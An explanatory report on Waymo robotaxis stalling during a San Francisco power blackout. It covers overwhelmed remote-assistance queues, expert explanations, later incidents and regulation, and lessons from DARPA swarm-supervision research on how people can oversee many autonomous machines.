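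Later reports do not provide an independent check on Waymo's figures. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which examined hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Its figures of almost 1,600 stops and about 60 retrieved cars come from the public hearings, where officials cited Waymo's data. The investigation adds that the city's dispatchers spent nearly three hours on calls with the company. An earlier Fast Company article used the city traffic centre's log of driverless-car incidents, according to Futurism's *Beta Tested*. That log depends on people reporting what they see. The city's transport agency told the regulator that municipal records could not give a complete view of the blackout (SFMTA, 2026).

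At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo called the number of stops a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and a judge reprimanded it for refusing to answer. The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. The true total may be far higher, but at the city's hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

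### Four explanations

Waymo blames the confirmation requests, a precaution it introduced when it had few cars and had since outgrown. They had worked in smaller outages. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the March hearing that the company had not paused the service immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure." In his view, the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but the company could not help so many of them at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

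Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspects that the cars' requests were badly organised. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says that companies in the industry often have inadequate systems for ranking, queuing and reassigning requests when there are too many to answer. He noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He presents this explanation as speculation, alongside two others: the cars may have lost their wireless connection, or they may have rejected the advice they received.

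William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars relied too much on people. He told CBS News that they could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. He told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to act without waiting for a person.

Waymo's account and its testimony both describe a surge of requests that reached the assistants and overwhelmed them. CBS News reports this testimony, but also says the cars lost communication with their base when the mobile network failed. That may have happened to some cars, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the requests got through.

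The four explanations are compatible, since an outdated precaution can create a badly organised queue, which then grows because managers suspend the service too late. But they lead to different remedies. Koopman's requires someone to recognise the emergency early, and Walker Smith's requires software that tracks which car is blocking which. Riggs's is the cheapest to operate, but its safety depends on how often an assistant's answer stops a car from doing something dangerous. If assistants nearly always say "go", their approval adds little except delay. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could manage most dark signals, but they do not show what would have happened without approval at the junctions where cars stopped to request it.

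### From the March hearing to the November storms

Waymo's main remedy was to send one message to its whole fleet. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now tell all its cars about a regional outage, so they no longer have to ask for help at each dark signal. If this works, it will replace hundreds of individual answers. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to rank urgent problems, but it would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

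The supervisors, San Francisco's elected legislators, had little power to insist because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The city's dispatchers and fire crews still deal with the consequences. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires.

A different problem arose on 4 July, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for the fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idled in the traffic until some ran out of battery and blocked the streets for hours. This could happen without any signals failing, so a software update about power cuts could not have prevented it. A remote assistant cannot move a car with a flat battery.

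People at the scene had trouble intervening too. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Lurie told California's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". He asked for state standards requiring a working override, more openness around major events, and proof that a fleet can handle a large incident. On 28 July he joined Congressman Kevin Mullin, who was proposing federal standards. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, says the standards are meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and clogging junctions.

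Just after the blackout, Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both wanted companies to need further permits once their fleets passed a certain size. According to GSMinfo, Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 4,000 cars about a year after the blackout. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would now cover about 57 cars instead of 36.

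In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) quotes the department as calling the company's driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hatlestad campaigns for public transport and opposes robotaxi expansion, but Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) also reports the restriction.

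A day later, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. The company paused its service at about 11 a.m. and said it had tracked the storm and already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo suspended all service in the city before the next storms, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no return date.

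Suspending robotaxi service in advance is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it needs only one decision by one manager. It works for a storm because forecasters give a day or more of warning, but nobody can give that warning for an earthquake or a substation fire. It also takes the service away when some people need it most. Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a hospital technician still has to get to work during a major event. A city that came to depend on robotaxis could not suspend them as easily as San Francisco can today.

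### One commander and a hundred robots

Military researchers have shown that one person can sometimes supervise far more machines than the fan-out estimate suggests. In a programme called OFFSET, run by the US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA, teams sent swarms of small drones and ground vehicles through mock towns. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the CCAST team's system, which was designed to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. A second team tested its system at five training sites over four years, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment on whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

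Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker estimated the workload of the CCAST team's commander during the programme's final exercise, using sensor readings from his body and his own reports. The estimate often passed the threshold for overload, though he still completed his missions. The researchers concluded in 2023 that one person could deploy a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds.

The commander could manage so many robots because he gave tasks to groups, such as surrounding a building, instead of answering each robot separately. The robots worked out their own routes. If 100 robots work in ten groups, he has only ten groups to supervise. An electricity company could use the same approach after a power cut. If 1,000 streets each had twenty chargers waiting for permission to restart, one person would need 333 hours to approve all 20,000 at a minute each. The company could instead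 approve a single plan that restarts the chargers in stages and keeps every street within its cable's limit.

However, we can learn little from the exercises about a city blackout. The commander had trained with his robots, knew the mission and could choose when to start each task. The army had cleared the area of ordinary traffic, and a drone that failed could stay where it fell, whereas a stalled robotaxi may have a passenger inside and an ambulance behind it. The study also measured only one commander, so we can't infer from it how most people would perform.

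Even with these advantages, the robots got in one another's way. The CCAST team's paper on congestion examines how to launch a larger swarm from a small area, a problem that more attention from the commander would not solve. The number of machines a person supervises can also change during a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines this, drawing on earlier research into how recent workload affects performance. Some of that research suggests that a change between low and high workload can improve multitasking, so a sudden surge may not always worsen a supervisor's performance.

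### Deciding which requests deserve attention

When there are more requests than people can answer, somebody has to decide which ones matter. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing autonomous software as a problem of allocating scarce attention. He argues that systems need a clear escalation policy that weighs the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of acting alone.

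A simple version of such a policy, with invented figures, shows why a rule that works on a quiet day can fail in an emergency. Let p be the chance that an assistant's answer prevents an accident, L the cost of that accident, w the cost to other road users of each minute the car stands still, and t the expected wait in minutes. The car should ask if

p × L > w × t

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, L is $50,000 and w is $2. The left side is $5, so asking is worthwhile as long as the wait is under two and a half minutes. If cars send 100 requests a minute and people answer 70, the queue passes 175 cars after about six minutes, and the wait exceeds that limit. From then on, a car should cross cautiously or pull over instead of asking and adding to the queue.

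The calculation has weaknesses because nobody knows p accurately for a rare event, and L may be a person's life. It also treats each car as independent, the mistake Walker Smith warned about. Each request for help delays every car behind it in the queue, so the fleet as a whole should stop requesting help sooner than any single car would.

Ranking the requests helps even when the total wait stays the same. In the queue of 600, a car blocking an ambulance would wait nearly nine minutes if assistants answered in order of arrival. If 60 of the 600 cars are blocking emergency vehicles or buses and their requests go first, the team can answer all 60 in under a minute, while the other 540 cars wait slightly longer. But the software needs information about which cars are in the way. Fire crews and bus drivers have some of that information and need a quick way to report it.

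Foster's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. He warns of misplaced trust. An assistant who has approved thousands of safe crossings may start to approve the rest without checking them.

### What people can be relied on to do

A modest team can handle occasional requests from a very large fleet if the requests arise independently. People can also make decisions that cover the whole fleet, such as suspending a service before a storm or telling every car how to treat traffic lights that are out. Unlike individual answers, these decisions take about as much effort for 4,000 cars as for 40. They depend on someone recognising the situation in time and on a clear rule about who may give the order.

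It is unsafe to rely on people to rescue hundreds of machines one at a time within a few minutes. More staff would help, but if a company kept 267 people ready for an emergency, most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Each machine therefore needs something reasonably safe to do when nobody answers. For a robotaxi, this usually means leaving the traffic lane and parking. Walker Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as fully able to drive itself under the industry's standard classification. Perrow's dilemma remains when even parking requires local judgement, for example on a street full of people leaving a fireworks display.

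Firefighters and police officers also need a way to move a machine themselves, without waiting on a hotline. They can see the street directly, while a remote assistant may see it only through a camera. But SFCTA reports that both the city and Waymo think the company already relies too heavily on first responders to remove its cars, so manual override cannot be the company's main plan.

Regulators could test this before the next blackout. A company could simulate several hundred simultaneous requests for help, leave them unanswered for ten minutes, and then count the cars still in traffic lanes. It could repeat the test with its normal staff and measure how long they take to clear the queue. The company would have to publish the results, including how long each car stood still. Hatlestad notes that Waymo still redacts the length of its stoppages from its reports to the state.
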